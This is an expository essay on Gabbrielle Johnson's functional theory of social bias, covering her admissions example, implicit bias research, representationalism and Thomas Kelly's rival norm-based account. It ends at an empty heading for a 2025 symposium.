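# Gabbrielle Johnson's "The Structure of Bias" and her functional theory of bias

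## The question: what do different biases have in common?

In "The Structure of Bias", published in the journal *Mind* in 2020, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson asks what makes someone biased for or against members of a social group. She defines a social bias by its function, which is to lead from the thought that a person belongs to a group to the thought that the person has a trait stereotypical of that group. She rejects as too narrow the usual view that a biased person has a stereotype or an attitude about the group, perhaps without knowing it.

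Johnson received her doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2019. After a one-year fellowship at New York University, she joined Claremont McKenna College, where she became an associate professor in 2026. She works mainly on the philosophy of psychology, especially perception and social cognition, and on the ethics of AI.

In her dissertation, *Cognition and the Structure of Bias*, Johnson imagines that Mary applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics and all three reject her. The first evaluator, Mr. T, is a traditionalist who has written a series of books arguing that women are naturally worse than men at abstract, logical thinking. The second, Ms. O, professes egalitarian principles, but Mary seems less suitable to her for reasons that she never spells out and that would not hold up under questioning. The third is a computer program trained on past admissions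 data about which students, once accepted, went on to successful careers in the field. Johnson calls the program Hal in the dissertation and MatGPT in *Varieties of Bias* (2024), where the case is otherwise unchanged.

All three evaluators start from Mary's being a woman and conclude that she is unsuitable for mathematics, but it is not obvious that the steps in between have anything in common. Mr. T has a theory, Ms. O has something closer to a hunch, and the program compares each new applicant with stored examples of success, most of them male. Johnson wants a theory of bias to explain both what unites such cases and how they differ (and, in her dissertation, why the differences matter). These aims are in tension, because the more closely one describes how each evaluator processes information, the less the three descriptions share.

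Racial bias may rest more on emotion or association, and age bias more on something like statistical reasoning. Johnson (2024) acknowledges in *The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias* that this sort of variety can make the search for a common nature look misguided, but she still thinks the search is worthwhile. If human bias and machine bias share only a name, there is little reason to expect research on one to help with the other.

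### Explicit and implicit bias

Mr. T's bias is explicit, in that he will say what he believes about women. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists studied this kind of bias by asking people about their views. In *The Psychology of Bias*, Johnson (2019) describes an early example from 1933, in which Katz and Braly gave 100 Princeton students a list of 84 adjectives and had them pick the ones that best characterized particular races and ethnicities. Most of the students paired African Americans with traits like "lazy" and "superstitious", and Germans with traits like "industrious". After the civil rights movement, answers to direct questions grew much milder, but the effects of racism did not decrease as much. Some people had presumably learned to keep their opinions to themselves, while others seemed to be sincere. Those who were sincere resemble Ms. O, whose bias is implicit, meaning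 that it shows in what she does and conflicts with what she says she believes.

Psychologists needed a way to study biases without relying on what people report about themselves. The best-known test is the Implicit Association Test, which Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In the version about race, a person sorts faces and words to the left or right of a screen as fast as possible. In some rounds black faces share a side with bad words and white faces with good words, and in others the pairings are swapped. The testers then compare the person's speed and errors between the two kinds of round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) cites a review covering more than 700,000 people, in which over 70 per cent of the white participants found the stereotypical pairing easier.

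Scores on such tests agree only loosely with what people say about themselves. The same encyclopedia entry puts the correlation at about 0.2 to 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement, though some of the gap comes from comparing tests and questionnaires that cover slightly different things. Fazio and colleagues found that the mismatch depended on how much people wanted to avoid being or seeming prejudiced. Test scores and self-reports agreed for people who cared little about this and often differed for people who cared a lot. Johnson calls the mismatch "divergence".

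This research faces two well-known doubts. People asked to predict their own scores are mostly right, so it may be wrong to call these biases unconscious. The scores also predict real discriminatory behaviour only modestly, and the size of the effect is still disputed. These doubts matter a great deal to anyone who wants to use the test on job applicants or police officers, but less to Johnson's question, which requires only that some people's judgments run in a stereotypical direction that their stated beliefs do not explain.

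### What an implicit bias might be

Many psychologists say that Ms. O's bias is a mental association. Someone who hears "salt" thinks "pepper" without deliberating, and in the same way the thought of a woman brings to Ms. O's mind the idea of being bad at mathematics, whatever she believes on reflection. On this view, we should expect what she avows to diverge from her sense that Mary is less suitable, because her avowals come from considered belief and that sense comes from a separate, more automatic mechanism.

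Implicit biases sometimes respond to reasons, which is hard to explain if they are associations. Repetition builds and breaks associations, so the quality of an argument should not affect them. In an experiment by Gregg and colleagues, people read a flattering story about one fictional tribe and an unflattering story about another, and their test scores came to favour the first tribe. The experimenters then said that the two stories had been switched by mistake, and this alone shrank the preference considerably. Briñol and colleagues gave people either a good argument for vegetables (they are healthy) or a weak one (they are popular at weddings), and only the good argument changed their scores.

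Such results led De Houwer, Mandelbaum and others to hold that an implicit bias is more like an unconscious belief, with a structure like that of a sentence. The structure is important to their case because a mind that reasons has to distinguish Rahul's loving Priya from Priya's loving Rahul, and a mere bundle of the associated ideas "Rahul", "loves" and "Priya" cannot do so. But if Ms. O's bias is a belief, it is an unusual one, harder to notice and control than her other beliefs. The evidence is also mixed. The preference for the first tribe shrank but did not go away, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the same paper by Gregg and colleagues for nearly the opposite conclusion, that implicit attitudes do not update as beliefs should.

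Eric Schwitzgebel avoids the choice by treating belief as a disposition to act and react in certain ways, rather than as a stored item. Ms. O has some of the dispositions of a person who thinks women are as good at mathematics as men and some of a person who does not, so she falls between believing it and not believing it. Tamar Gendler proposes a new kind of mental state, the "alief", which combines a thought, a feeling and an impulse to act. In *The Psychology Of Bias*, a blog post with the same title as her chapter, Johnson is wary of new categories like these. She argues that a state tailored to explain exactly what psychologists need explained is too convenient and may explain nothing.

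The association and belief accounts of bias share an assumption. Toribio (2018), who argues against the belief account in *Implicit Bias*, treats their dispute as one about the format of a representation, meaning a mental state that stands for something or presents the world as being a certain way. Both accounts hold that Ms. O's mind contains some representation linking women with being bad at mathematics, and that her bias consists in having it. Johnson calls this assumption representationalism. It is the standard view, but not a universal one. Schwitzgebel does not hold it, and *Understanding implicit bias*, a more recent defence of a dispositional view, treats representationalism as the main view to argue against.

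Representationalism seemed natural because psychologists have explained what people do by how they represent the world ever since the decline of behaviourism, which tried to explain conduct by stimulus and response alone. A woman goes to a certain restaurant for lunch because she believes that it has the best guacamole. A man rejects female applicants because he believes that women cannot do mathematics. Mr. T fits this pattern, and Johnson thinks that theorists took him as their model for everyone else. When people like Ms. O came to attention, the obvious move was to assume that they had the same kind of representations as Mr. T, but hidden ones.

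The program Hal makes it less obvious that a bias must involve a represented stereotype. Nobody gave Hal a theory about women, and in the dissertation Johnson locates its bias in how its informational states are organized, even where none of those states is about a stereotype. The *Mind* paper argues that a person, too, can have a bias whose content is not represented anywhere in her mind.

### Going beyond the evidence

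Even if the three evaluators need not share a representation, they may all have to draw conclusions that their evidence does not guarantee. For example, someone who sees a wet street in the morning may sensibly conclude that it rained overnight, but a street-cleaning lorry or a burst pipe could also have wet the street. This is induction, a word that Johnson uses broadly for any inference whose conclusion goes beyond what its premises contain, including generalization from past cases and inference to the best explanation.

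Induction is risky because of underdetermination, which means that the available evidence fits more than one conclusion. Further observation can rule out some conclusions and still leave several. If the cars parked along the street are dry, the observer can rule out rain, but not the lorry or the burst pipe. To choose between those two, she must rely on something besides what she can see, such as a tendency to expect lorries before burst pipes. She may have acquired that tendency from earlier mornings, but those mornings are also compatible with more than one expectation about this one.

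In Johnson's general sense, a bias is an assumption or tendency, not itself part of the evidence, that systematically favours some conclusions over others that fit the evidence equally well. A bias in this sense need not be a fault. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, also takes the basic meaning of "bias" to be just a bent or tendency.

Mary's three evaluators are in the same position as the person at the window. The fact that Mary is a woman does not settle whether she is suited to a mathematics programme, yet all three start from that fact and reach similar verdicts. Johnson thinks this is something they have in common.

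### What sort of definition this is

People call coins, newspapers, political parties, visual systems and algorithms biased, and no definition is likely to fit every such use. Johnson instead offers what philosophers call a Carnapian explication, after Rudolf Carnap, who first described the method in the 1940s. *Broadening Explication*, a thesis on Carnap's method, describes explicating a concept as, roughly, replacing it with a similar one that is more useful for theory. Carnap's example was "fish". The everyday word once included whales, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept about which they could say much more. The earlier usage is no objection to the zoologists' concept. Carnap asked that the new concept be reasonably similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and, if possible, simple.

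Johnson's account should face the same tests. She counts as biases some tendencies that no one would complain about, but that alone is no objection. Her departure from ordinary speech does have to be useful, and Johnson says the concept should help people investigate bias and do something about it. The demand for similarity also constrains her account somewhat. Calling a person biased usually means accusing her of something, and an explication that lost all connection with that accusation would be about something other than bias.

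An appeal to explication cannot decide between rival theories either, because defenders of each can make it. Thomas Kelly, who holds that a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm, describes his account in the same terms. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias* quotes him as aiming at "the theoretically interesting and important notion in the vicinity". The dispute between Kelly and Johnson is therefore about which concept is more useful, and for which purposes.

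"The Structure of Bias" aims to explain something about minds, so its formal definition covers only psychological social bias. This is a mental entity that takes in mental states, such as the belief that Mary is a woman, and produces further mental states, such as the belief that she is unsuited to mathematics. Psychological social bias is one kind of bias in general. Johnson later made this connection explicit by including the response to underdetermination in the definition of social bias.

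In *Algorithmic Bias*, also published in 2020, Johnson compares human bias with bias in machine learning, and in a 2023 paper she considers whether algorithms can be free of values. Her two 2024 papers set out the general notion of bias and examine how social biases in perception differ from those in thought. PhilPeople lists two 2025 publications by her, a commentary on Kelly's book and a paper on machine learning about innocuous-looking features that can stand in for race or sex.

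The restriction to mental states makes the program hard to classify. Johnson counts it among her three cases of social bias, but in 2024 she still describes social bias as a mental entity. Either MatGPT's internal states are mental in some thin sense, which a theorist who takes thinking to be a kind of computation might accept, or the program has no psychological bias and only contains something that serves the same function.

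## Biases that are nowhere represented, and the functional definition

Johnson's case against representationalism begins with two people who reach the same conclusion about a third. In *Algorithmic Bias*, Johnson reuses an example from the *Mind* paper, in which an academic tries to help his colleague Jan join a Zoom interview. When asked why, he explains that he thinks Jan is bad with computers because Jan is elderly and elderly people are bad with computers.

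A second colleague also tries to help. She too thinks that Jan is elderly and concludes that Jan is bad with computers, but she cannot explain why. If asked, she says that elderly people are just as good with computers as anyone else. She moves from the same belief to the same conclusion as the first colleague, but without the general claim that he used to connect them.

One explanation is that she believes the general claim unconsciously. Johnson accepts that this would account for the case, but so would other things. Suppose the second colleague remembers many people, young and old, and how each got on with computers. When she meets Jan, she unconsciously compares Jan with the people she remembers who are closest to Jan in age. Most of them struggled, so she expects Jan to struggle. A simple kind of learning program, which classifies a new case by its nearest neighbours, works the same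 way. The colleague has memories of particular people and a tendency to compare people by age, but she never represents elderly people in general as bad with computers.

Johnson uses the term "bias-construct" for whatever states and processes lead a person from the group membership to the stereotypical trait. The first colleague's bias-construct is his belief about elderly people and his ability to draw inferences from it. If the second colleague's bias-construct consists of memories and a way of comparing them, her bias is what Johnson calls "truly implicit". She doesn't represent its content anywhere, and it shows only in how she gets from some thoughts to others.

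In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson illustrates the idea with an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player is surprised when her opponent complains that she is always scheming to get her queen out early. She was conscious of each move as she made it, but she never noticed the pattern. Johnson describes an unconscious belief as lying "below" consciousness, because it is present in the mind but out of reach. The chess player's tendency lies "above" consciousness because it exists only in the pattern of her moves, so she would not find it by looking inward for a hidden thought about the queen.

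The argument against representationalism can be set out in four steps:

1. If representationalism is true, anyone who is biased against a group has a representation with the content of that bias, such as a belief that elderly people are bad with computers.
2. A mind could go systematically from a person's being elderly to that person's being bad with computers without having any such representation.
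3. Someone with a mind like that would be biased against elderly people.
4. So representationalism is false as a general theory of bias.

The third step relies on what we use the word "bias" to explain. Johnson (2023), in *Unconscious Perception and Unconscious Bias*, notes that if we ask why someone keeps reacting the same way to different members of a group, "because they have a bias against that social group" is a perfectly good answer. It seems as good an answer for the second colleague as for the first. A representationalist could reserve the word for people who hold stereotypes, but would then need another word for the second colleague, who treats Jan exactly as the first does.

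### Possible or actual?

In the second step, Johnson claims only that such a mind is possible. In the introduction to *Algorithmic Bias*, she makes the stronger claim that some human biases are nowhere represented, but her argument there shows only that some may be. She describes a mechanism that would produce the second colleague's judgment but cites no experiment showing that a person's bias works that way.

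A single possible counterexample refutes representationalists if they are claiming to say what it is to have a bias, but not if they are offering a hypothesis about how human minds happen to work. For example, a psychologist might think that biases are unconscious beliefs because good arguments sometimes change people's test scores. She can accept everything Johnson says about the second colleague and still doubt that any real people are like that.

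There is some reason to think that minds follow rules they do not represent. Someone who believes the museum closes on Tuesdays, and that today is Tuesday, concludes that it is closed without consulting a further belief about which arguments are valid. Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895 that she could not always consult one, because she would then need another rule for applying that belief, and so on forever. Johnson gives an example from vision, in which a white berry under blue light sends mostly blue light to the eye, but people still see it as white because the visual system subtracts the surrounding light. The system works as if it assumed the lighting is uniform, and Johnson thinks this assumption is arguably built into the process rather than stored as a separate representation. These examples make truly implicit bias less strange, but they do not show that people handle what they have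 learned about social groups in the same way.

Experiments on whether people know about their own biases do not settle the matter either. People can often predict their scores on the Implicit Association Test by attending to their gut reactions to the pictures. Johnson observes that this makes them aware of what the bias-construct produces, but perhaps not of the bias-construct itself. Hahn and Goedderz, whom she cites, suggest that people are often unaware of these biases until they see something that triggers a reaction. We should expect this whether the second colleague has an unconscious belief or only memories and a habit of comparison.

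If some biases are associations, truly implicit biases, whose content people do not represent, may be common. Johnson says that psychologists do not usually take a network of associations to represent how its concepts are related. When the thought of an elderly person brings "frail" to mind, the link between the two ideas need not represent elderly people as frail. This also makes the disagreement with representationalism less sharp, because associationists were supposed to be representationalists.

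### Two replies for the representationalist

A representationalist can reply that the second colleague represents the stereotype tacitly, just as most people believe that there are no elephants on the moon, although few have ever had the thought. But if "tacitly represents" means only that her thoughts follow one another as they would if she held the stereotype, then the representationalist and Johnson agree about everything in her head. The representationalist also can no longer use the stereotype to explain why she moves from "elderly" to "bad with computers", because having a tacit stereotype of this sort just consists in making that move.

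It is also unclear exactly what she would be tacitly representing. Her behaviour might equally fit "elderly people are bad with computers", "most elderly people are bad with computers" or "people of about Jan's age are bad with computers". Johnson thinks this indeterminacy is typical of biases built into a process, and compares her view to Alex Madva's claim that the content of implicit biases is indeterminate.

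A better reply is that the second colleague's memories are themselves the representation of the bias. They are about elderly people and computers, and as the case is described, she would not have the bias without them. But each memory concerns only one person, and all of them may be accurate. She could also keep every memory and lose the bias if she started comparing people by occupation instead of age. So the bias cannot consist of the memories alone.

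Some psychologists think that a concept is just a store of remembered examples and a way of comparing new things with them. On that view, a person's memories of elderly people and her way of comparing new people with them make up her concept of an elderly person, and it is natural to call that concept a stereotype. Johnson says we could think of the equivalent computer program's whole set of examples as reflecting the stereotype, but she denies that the program contains the stereotype as an explicit rule. Johnson's argument therefore works well against anyone who thinks that a biased mind must contain a general belief or rule about the group, but less well against a representationalist who doesn't require one.

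### The definition

The two colleagues' thinking clearly starts and ends in the same places, and Johnson's account of social bias is built on this. The *Mind* paper defines a social bias as a mental entity whose inputs and outputs are both propositional mental states, and which takes a person from one to the other "in a way that instantiates social-kind inductions".

"Mental entity" is deliberately vague so that it can cover a belief, an association, or a set of memories and a way of using them. In her 2023 chapter, Johnson reserves the word "bias" for the bias-construct. The thought that Jan is elderly is the "bias-input", and the conclusion about Jan is the "bias-output". If someone then avoids Jan in the hallway, that is a "bias-action". In everyday speech, we might call any of these three a bias.

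A propositional state is normally one whose content a sentence can express, such as the belief that Jan is elderly. Johnson also counts picture-like states if they have enough structure to attribute a property to an individual, as she explains in *Varieties of Bias*, citing a footnote in the *Mind* paper. Seeing Jan as elderly would qualify, even if the content of the experience is closer to "that elderly person" than to "that person is elderly". By 2024 she was writing "structured" instead of "propositional".

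Some of her examples are hard to fit even to this broader reading. In the 2023 chapter she describes a person who sees Jan and has the concepts "wise", "frail" and "forgetful" activated, which leave him with an overall negative feeling that she counts as the bias-output. If the feeling is a dislike of Jan, it may have the required structure, but if it is only a passing unpleasantness, it is hard to see what property it attributes to anyone.

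A social-kind induction is an inference from someone's social group to a trait that supposedly goes with it. In her dissertation, *Cognition and the Structure of Bias*, Johnson writes "mimics" where the *Mind* paper has "instantiates", and she returned to "mimic" in 2024. "Mimic" seems to suit the second colleague better, because she may never generalize about elderly people but still reaches the conclusion that a generalization would have led her to.

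In *The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias*, Johnson restates the definition as three conditions. A social bias is a response to underdetermination, its inputs typically place an individual in a social category, and its outputs systematically attribute to the individual a feature stereotypical of that category. The input need not be accurate. If the second colleague mistakes a grey-haired man of forty for a pensioner and rushes to help him with his laptop, she shows the same bias.

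The condition on inputs conflicts with another case in *Algorithmic Bias*. A third colleague never considers Jan's age. He knows she strongly trusts Fox News, whose median viewer is 65, and concludes that she is bad with computers. Johnson says he has a bias that causes him to treat elderly people as bad with computers. Yet he does not place Jan in the category of elderly people, so by the definition he should not have a social bias against them.

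In the 2023 chapter, Johnson is more cautious about a similar case. She imagines a man called Mark who chooses which philosophy papers to read by their citation counts, without registering the authors' names or genders. If papers by women have fewer citations, he will tend to ignore them. Johnson says Mark does not obviously have a bias against women, or at least that his bias differs importantly from that of someone who sorts papers by gender. This view fits her definition better than what she says about the third colleague.

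### How the view differs from dispositionalism

Mark's case also gives Johnson an argument against treating a bias as just a disposition to behave in certain ways. Jan De Houwer proposed in 2019 that implicit bias is a kind of behaviour. But a company that hires only frequent users of its social media platform may turn away the same people as a company that rejects applicants for being old, and then we cannot tell the two apart by looking only at whom they hire. Johnson would have us check whether the recruiters also reject applicants they wrongly believe to be elderly. If they do, we have evidence that they are responding to age as such.

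This argument has less force against Schwitzgebel, whose account includes dispositions to think and feel as well as to behave. He can say that the second colleague is disposed to judge people incompetent with computers when she takes them to be elderly. Unlike Johnson, though, he treats an attitude as a feature of the whole person, so her sincere egalitarian remarks count against saying that she simply believes the stereotype. On Johnson's account, she has the bias if something in her mind plays the right role, whatever else she believes.

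Johnson also expects that some states and processes explain the second colleague's judgments. *Understanding implicit bias* defends dispositionalism but concedes that the view has convinced few representationalists, largely because it cannot offer such explanations. The paper suggests reconsidering what makes an explanation good.

Johnson's definition does not supply the explanation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicit Bias* classifies her account as functionalist and describes it as agnostic about some of the psychology. We learn little from being told that the second colleague thinks Jan is bad with computers because something in that colleague leads from "elderly" to "bad with computers". In *The Psychology of Bias*, Johnson warns against explaining intelligent behaviour by something equally mysterious inside the head, and compares this to the little people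 who control a girl's reactions in the film *Inside Out*. The best defence of her definition is that psychologists can use it to work out what to look for, though the explanation has to come from what they find.

### One role, different mechanisms

A clock may run on a pendulum or a quartz crystal, because a clock is defined by what it does. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. Johnson argues that social bias is multiply realizable too, and that the mechanism behind it matters a great deal. Her main example is a bias whose content is roughly that men are dangerous. Its input is that someone is a man, and its output is that he is dangerous.

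In thought, this bias may rest on what psychologists call essentialism, the assumption that members of a category share a hidden nature that causes their visible traits. People tend to think of animals this way. They assume that something about being a tiger makes an animal striped and fierce, and that a tiger without stripes is still a tiger. Someone who thinks of men similarly will expect a man to be dangerous by nature, even if he seems gentle.

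Johnson cites a 2009 study by Taylor and colleagues as evidence that people essentialize gender from an early age. Children aged 5 to 10 heard a story about a baby sent to an island where everyone else was of the opposite sex, either a boy in the care of his aunt or a girl in the care of her uncle. The experimenters asked, for example, whether the child would later prefer tea sets or toy trucks, or want to be a nurse or a firefighter. The children reliably based their predictions on the baby's sex, though less often than for physical traits. If they had thought such preferences came entirely from the people around a child, they should have predicted the opposite. The experimenters did not ask about danger, however, and Johnson notes that similar experiments about race did not find the same pattern for behaviour.

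In perception, the bias may rest on statistics alone. The visual system may have registered that two features often occur together, without any assumption about why. Perception does seem to pick up social regularities like this. People recognize faces of their own race better than other faces, and this difference emerges in the first six months of life, as infants adapt to the faces around them. But Johnson acknowledges that no uncontroversial evidence shows perception connecting being a man with being dangerous, as it does in her example. She argues only that the example is not far-fetched, since even cautious theorists allow that people can see things as dangerous, and psychologists are still debating how perceptions of race and gender affect perceptions of threat.

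If men really are dangerous more often than women, Louise Antony would say there is nothing epistemically wrong with going from "man" to "dangerous", however unjust the causes of the correlation or the results of relying on it. Johnson thinks this may be right about perception, whose function is to track such regularities, but is wrong about essentialist thought, because no essence common to all and only men makes them dangerous. Similarly, two people may both expect women to apologize often, one because he thinks women are submissive by nature and the other because she thinks social pressure has taught them to defer. They will make the same predictions, but only the first relies on a false assumption about biology.

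This distinction is sensible, but it gives some support to the representationalist who talks of tacit content. Johnson suggests that people may not represent an essence. Thinking of someone as a man may instead trigger an inborn mechanism that makes them infer as if there were one. Yet she criticizes the resulting bias for its false assumption. If nothing in the mind represents that assumption, something else must make it an assumption about essences rather than mere correlations, and Johnson appeals to the mechanism's history. On one hypothesis, the mechanism developed for reasoning about animals and plants, and people came to apply it to social groups, where its assumption is false. Her criticism therefore depends on a hypothesis that psychologists dispute.

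The remedies differ as well. For a perceptual bias, Johnson recommends repeated exposure to people who do not fit the stereotype. Training has shifted even adults' visual assumption that light comes from above, and a 2023 study by Lall and Tanaka suggests that sustained training can reduce the difference in recognizing faces. Such exposure is less effective against an essentialist bias, because someone who believes in a hidden nature can treat every gentle man as an exception. For this kind of bias, Johnson recommends changing how people explain group differences, for instance by pointing to the social circumstances that produce them. She also suggests avoiding nouns that make a trait sound like a fixed identity, such as "a homosexual".

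No method tried so far has completely removed anyone's biases. Johnson says we should expect this if one person can have the same bias in both perception and thought, since a treatment for one may leave the other intact. This is a reasonable explanation, but she admits that people may also resist adopting methods that work.

Muhammad Ali Khalidi and Joshua Mugg doubt that mechanisms as different as these belong to a single kind. As Johnson reports in *Varieties of Bias*, they think a cognitive kind should have a common causal origin, and that bias probably doesn't have one. She replies that the concept's role in psychological explanation is what matters, and that not all such explanation is causal. Her own advice about evaluation and treatment depends mostly on how the mechanisms differ, which supports Khalidi and Mugg's view. But it also depends on recognizing that a man who no longer sees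 other men as threatening may still think of them as dangerous by nature. To describe him as only partly cured, we need a concept of bias that covers both.

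## Why some bias is indispensable, and whether bias is bad by definition

Johnson's general concept of bias covers far more than prejudice. She thinks that anyone who learns from experience has biases and could not do without them. Starting from underdetermination, Johnson argues in *Varieties of Bias*, in effect, as follows:

1. The evidence that a finite mind can gather always fits more than one conclusion about the world.
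2. People nevertheless reach definite conclusions, and they reach similar ones in similar circumstances.
3. The evidence alone cannot explain this, so something else must favour some conclusions over others.
4. Whatever does so systematically is a bias.
5. So there is no induction without bias.

The steps allow an exception, since someone could choose among the remaining conclusions by rolling dice and so have no bias. But she would not learn much, because her guesses about new cases would not depend on what she has already seen.

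Evidence can support one conclusion more strongly than another even when it is compatible with both, but only for someone who already has the right sort of bias. A thousand sunrises, for example, are a reason to expect another tomorrow, though they do not guarantee it. As Antony explains David Hume's view, past sunrises are a reason to expect another only if the future tends to resemble the past. Nobody can learn this principle from experience, because using experience as evidence already relies on it. Hume concluded that the disposition to reason this way must be innate.

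### Bumps and hollows

Johnson's main example comes from vision. The image on the retina is flat, and any flat image could have come from many different three-dimensional scenes. Suppose two grey circles are side by side on a page, one lighter at the top and the other lighter at the bottom. Most people see the first as a bump and the second as a hollow. The same light would reach the eye if the bump and the hollow were swapped and lit from below, or if both circles were flat and shaded, as they actually are on the page.

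People see a bump and a hollow because the visual system works as if light came from above, which would brighten the top of a bump and the bottom of a hollow. The evidence is the pattern on the retina, the possible conclusions are the scenes that could have produced it, and the bias is the assumption about where the light is. The bias leads to a wrong conclusion about the page, but it is still good to have, because light outside pictures usually comes from above.

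Another of Johnson's pictures shows spots of various elliptical shapes, which look like round spots on a slanted surface. The visual system works as if the spots were all about the same size and shape. Few people could discover this assumption by introspection, and vision scientists learned about such assumptions by studying vision from the outside.

The value of a visual bias also depends on the surroundings. Johnson imagines deep-sea creatures whose light comes mostly from cracks in the sea floor. They would do better assuming that light comes from below, and they would see a hollow where we see a bump.

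### What Johnson takes from Louise Antony

Much of this argument comes from the philosopher Louise Antony, who has been developing it since the early 1990s. Antony opposes the view that an objective person goes strictly by the evidence and brings nothing else to it. She calls this view "Dragnet Objectivity", after the detective in an old television series who wanted witnesses to give him just the facts. She argues that anyone who managed to go only by the evidence would end up with less knowledge.

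Johnson builds on W. V. O. Quine, who assumed that people know a good deal about the world and asked how they learn it from so little evidence. Part of his answer was that we are born with a preference for simple hypotheses and a sense of which things resemble one another. Noam Chomsky argued similarly about language. Children master their native grammar by about age four, though what they hear fits many possible grammars, so he concluded that they must be born with something that narrows the choice. In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell made a parallel argument about programs that learn.

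Antony was addressing a problem she calls the "Bias Paradox". In the 1980s, feminist scholars showed that men's dominance of fields like history and biology had distorted the work done there. Some feminists also argued that impartiality is an impossible ideal. But if nobody can be impartial, it is hard to say what is wrong with male bias in particular. Antony's solution is to judge a bias by whether it tends to lead to the truth. In *The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias*, Johnson credits her with this test and calls it "a good start".

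In her 2022 lecture, Antony puts more weight on the environment. People readily agree that ticks carry Lyme disease, although only a tiny fraction of ticks do. Antony thinks this habit of generalizing from a few striking cases is usually harmless and often efficient. But after the September 11 attacks, the same habit encouraged hostile beliefs about Muslims in general. She concludes that in such cases "the problem lies with the environment, not the biases".

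Antony says something similar about love. Parents have to favour their own children, because few people could do all that a child needs out of duty alone. In a society where some children have no decent school or doctor, this favouritism makes inequality worse. Her remedy is to provide both for every child rather than tell parents to be impartial.

Blaming the environment makes sense for the deep-sea creatures and perhaps for parents, but less so for Mr. T, whose theory about women would be false even if his predictions came true. Johnson mainly adds to Antony's test by asking how a bias works as well as how often it is right. She also uses her definition of social bias to apply the general argument to it.

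### What the argument does not show

Johnson writes that we rely on social biases "just as we rely on visual perceptual biases to navigate our physical environment". The argument doesn't establish this, because it shows only that every learner needs some bias, which need not be about sex, race or age. An evaluator who ignores Mary's sex and looks only at her marks still goes beyond the evidence by assuming that people who did well in earlier courses will do well in later ones. That assumption is a bias in Johnson's general sense, but it isn't a social bias.

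The argument also gives no reason to think that any given social bias is reliable. Evolution and learning shaped the visual system's assumptions over a long period, in an environment where they mostly worked. No comparable history supports Mr. T's views about women. Even a reliable social bias may be wrong to act on. Suppose women leave a certain mathematics programme more often than men because the staff treat them badly. An evaluator who correctly predicts this and rejects Mary because of it penalises her for the staff's behaviour.

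Some philosophers would rather not use a neutral concept of bias. In *The ‘Bias’ in Implicit Bias*, Holroyd (2014) objects that some biases might be helpful on Antony's understanding of the word, while researchers studying implicit bias must identify the associations that are a problem. Johnson could agree that this is the purpose of the research. She wants a neutral concept so that we can study how biases work without first deciding which ones are bad. That decision partly depends on facts about a bias's origins and effects, which we may not yet know.

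Research on mental shortcuts gives Johnson some support. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied how these shortcuts lead to systematic errors, for example when people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Gerd Gigerenzer stressed that shortcuts are fast and often do as well as more careful methods. Johnson sides more with Gigerenzer, but a neutral concept of bias is compatible with both findings, since the same shortcut may work well in one setting and badly in another.

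Because Johnson's account of bias is neutral, she needs a separate account of what makes bad biases bad. Her questions about truth and mechanism deal mainly with errors in reasoning, and an evaluator who correctly predicts that Mary will drop out may make no such error. Johnson says that future work should identify the moral, epistemic and other norms that apply to perceptual systems, machines and communities, as well as to individual people. Thomas Kelly's account of bias starts from norms like these.

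### Kelly's account

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), Kelly thinks biased people systematically depart from genuine norms, such as believing what the evidence supports and treating people with respect. On this view, if Ms. O overlooks Mary's excellent marks, she departs from the norm about evidence, and if she regularly does this with women, she is biased against them. Kelly can agree with Johnson that something besides evidence must guide our conclusions without having to call it a bias.

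According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kelly also distinguishes a pejorative sense of "bias", which involves departing from a genuine norm, from a non-pejorative sense, which involves departing only from a standard. A coin that usually lands heads is biased in the non-pejorative sense, because it departs from the standard of a fair coin but violates no genuine norm.

Kelly's account explains why calling someone biased is normally a criticism. It also explains why two people can agree about every story a newspaper printed last year but disagree about whether the newspaper is biased. They have different ideas of what fair coverage would have been. In the abstract of a 2024 paper, listed in PhilArchive's *Citations of The Structure of Bias*, Kelly adds that people accused of bias often answer that their accuser is the biased one. We should expect this if each side judges the other by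 its own norms.

Kelly gives a similar explanation of the "bias blind spot", people's tendency to think they are less biased than others. A person who examines her own opinions judges them by norms she already accepts, so they usually pass. When she applies the same norms to people who don't share them, those people often fail. Johnson can explain why we miss our own biases, since she thinks many are inaccessible to introspection, but she has less to say about why we so readily find bias in other people.

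Some systematic departures from norms are not biases, which is a difficulty for Kelly. Johnson's example is a person who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle". Kelly himself mentions people who make the same mistake every time they do long division. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds a basketball referee who regularly penalizes the attacking player for collisions that are the defender's fault, equally often for both teams. The referee breaks the rules consistently, but he seems incompetent rather than biased.

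Kelly replies that he is offering an explication, which may depart from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer doubts that these cases are marginal, because people who regularly make the same error in logic would also count as biased on his account. *AI biases as asymmetries* raises a related objection to David Danks and Alex London, whose definition of bias as any deviation from a standard would make every crime a bias. Kelly avoids part of this problem by requiring the departure to be systematic, but his definition may still count a career burglar as biased.

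Some biases don't seem to depart from any genuine norm. The visual system does nothing wrong by working as if light came from above, but vision scientists still call this a bias. Kelly takes such uses of the word seriously and looks for something that good and bad biases have in common.

### Buridan's ass

Kelly suggests that they break an apparent rule of symmetry, which is to treat like cases alike. He does not think we should always follow this rule, and he illustrates why with the old story of Buridan's ass. A donkey stands exactly halfway between two identical bales of hay. If it insisted on treating them alike, it would never move and would starve. A donkey that always went left would be better off, and it would have something like a bias.

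Johnson thinks the donkey example connects her account with Kelly's. Nothing about the bales determines which one the donkey should eat, so it faces a kind of underdetermination, and its habit of going left is a systematic response. Kelly sees the habit as breaking a symmetry, while Johnson sees it as settling a choice that the facts leave open. She concludes that, on both accounts, biases arise when it is impossible to stay neutral between the options.

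This works for the donkey, but not for every broken symmetry. Suppose a department has two places and two applicants, a man and a woman with equally excellent records, and the evaluator admits only the man. He has treated like cases differently, but he was never stuck between them. Whatever assumption let him infer the man's suitability from his record would also have let him infer the woman's from hers. His bias against women kept him from a conclusion that his other assumptions already supported, rather than helping him reach one he couldn't have reached without it.

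### The 2025 symposium

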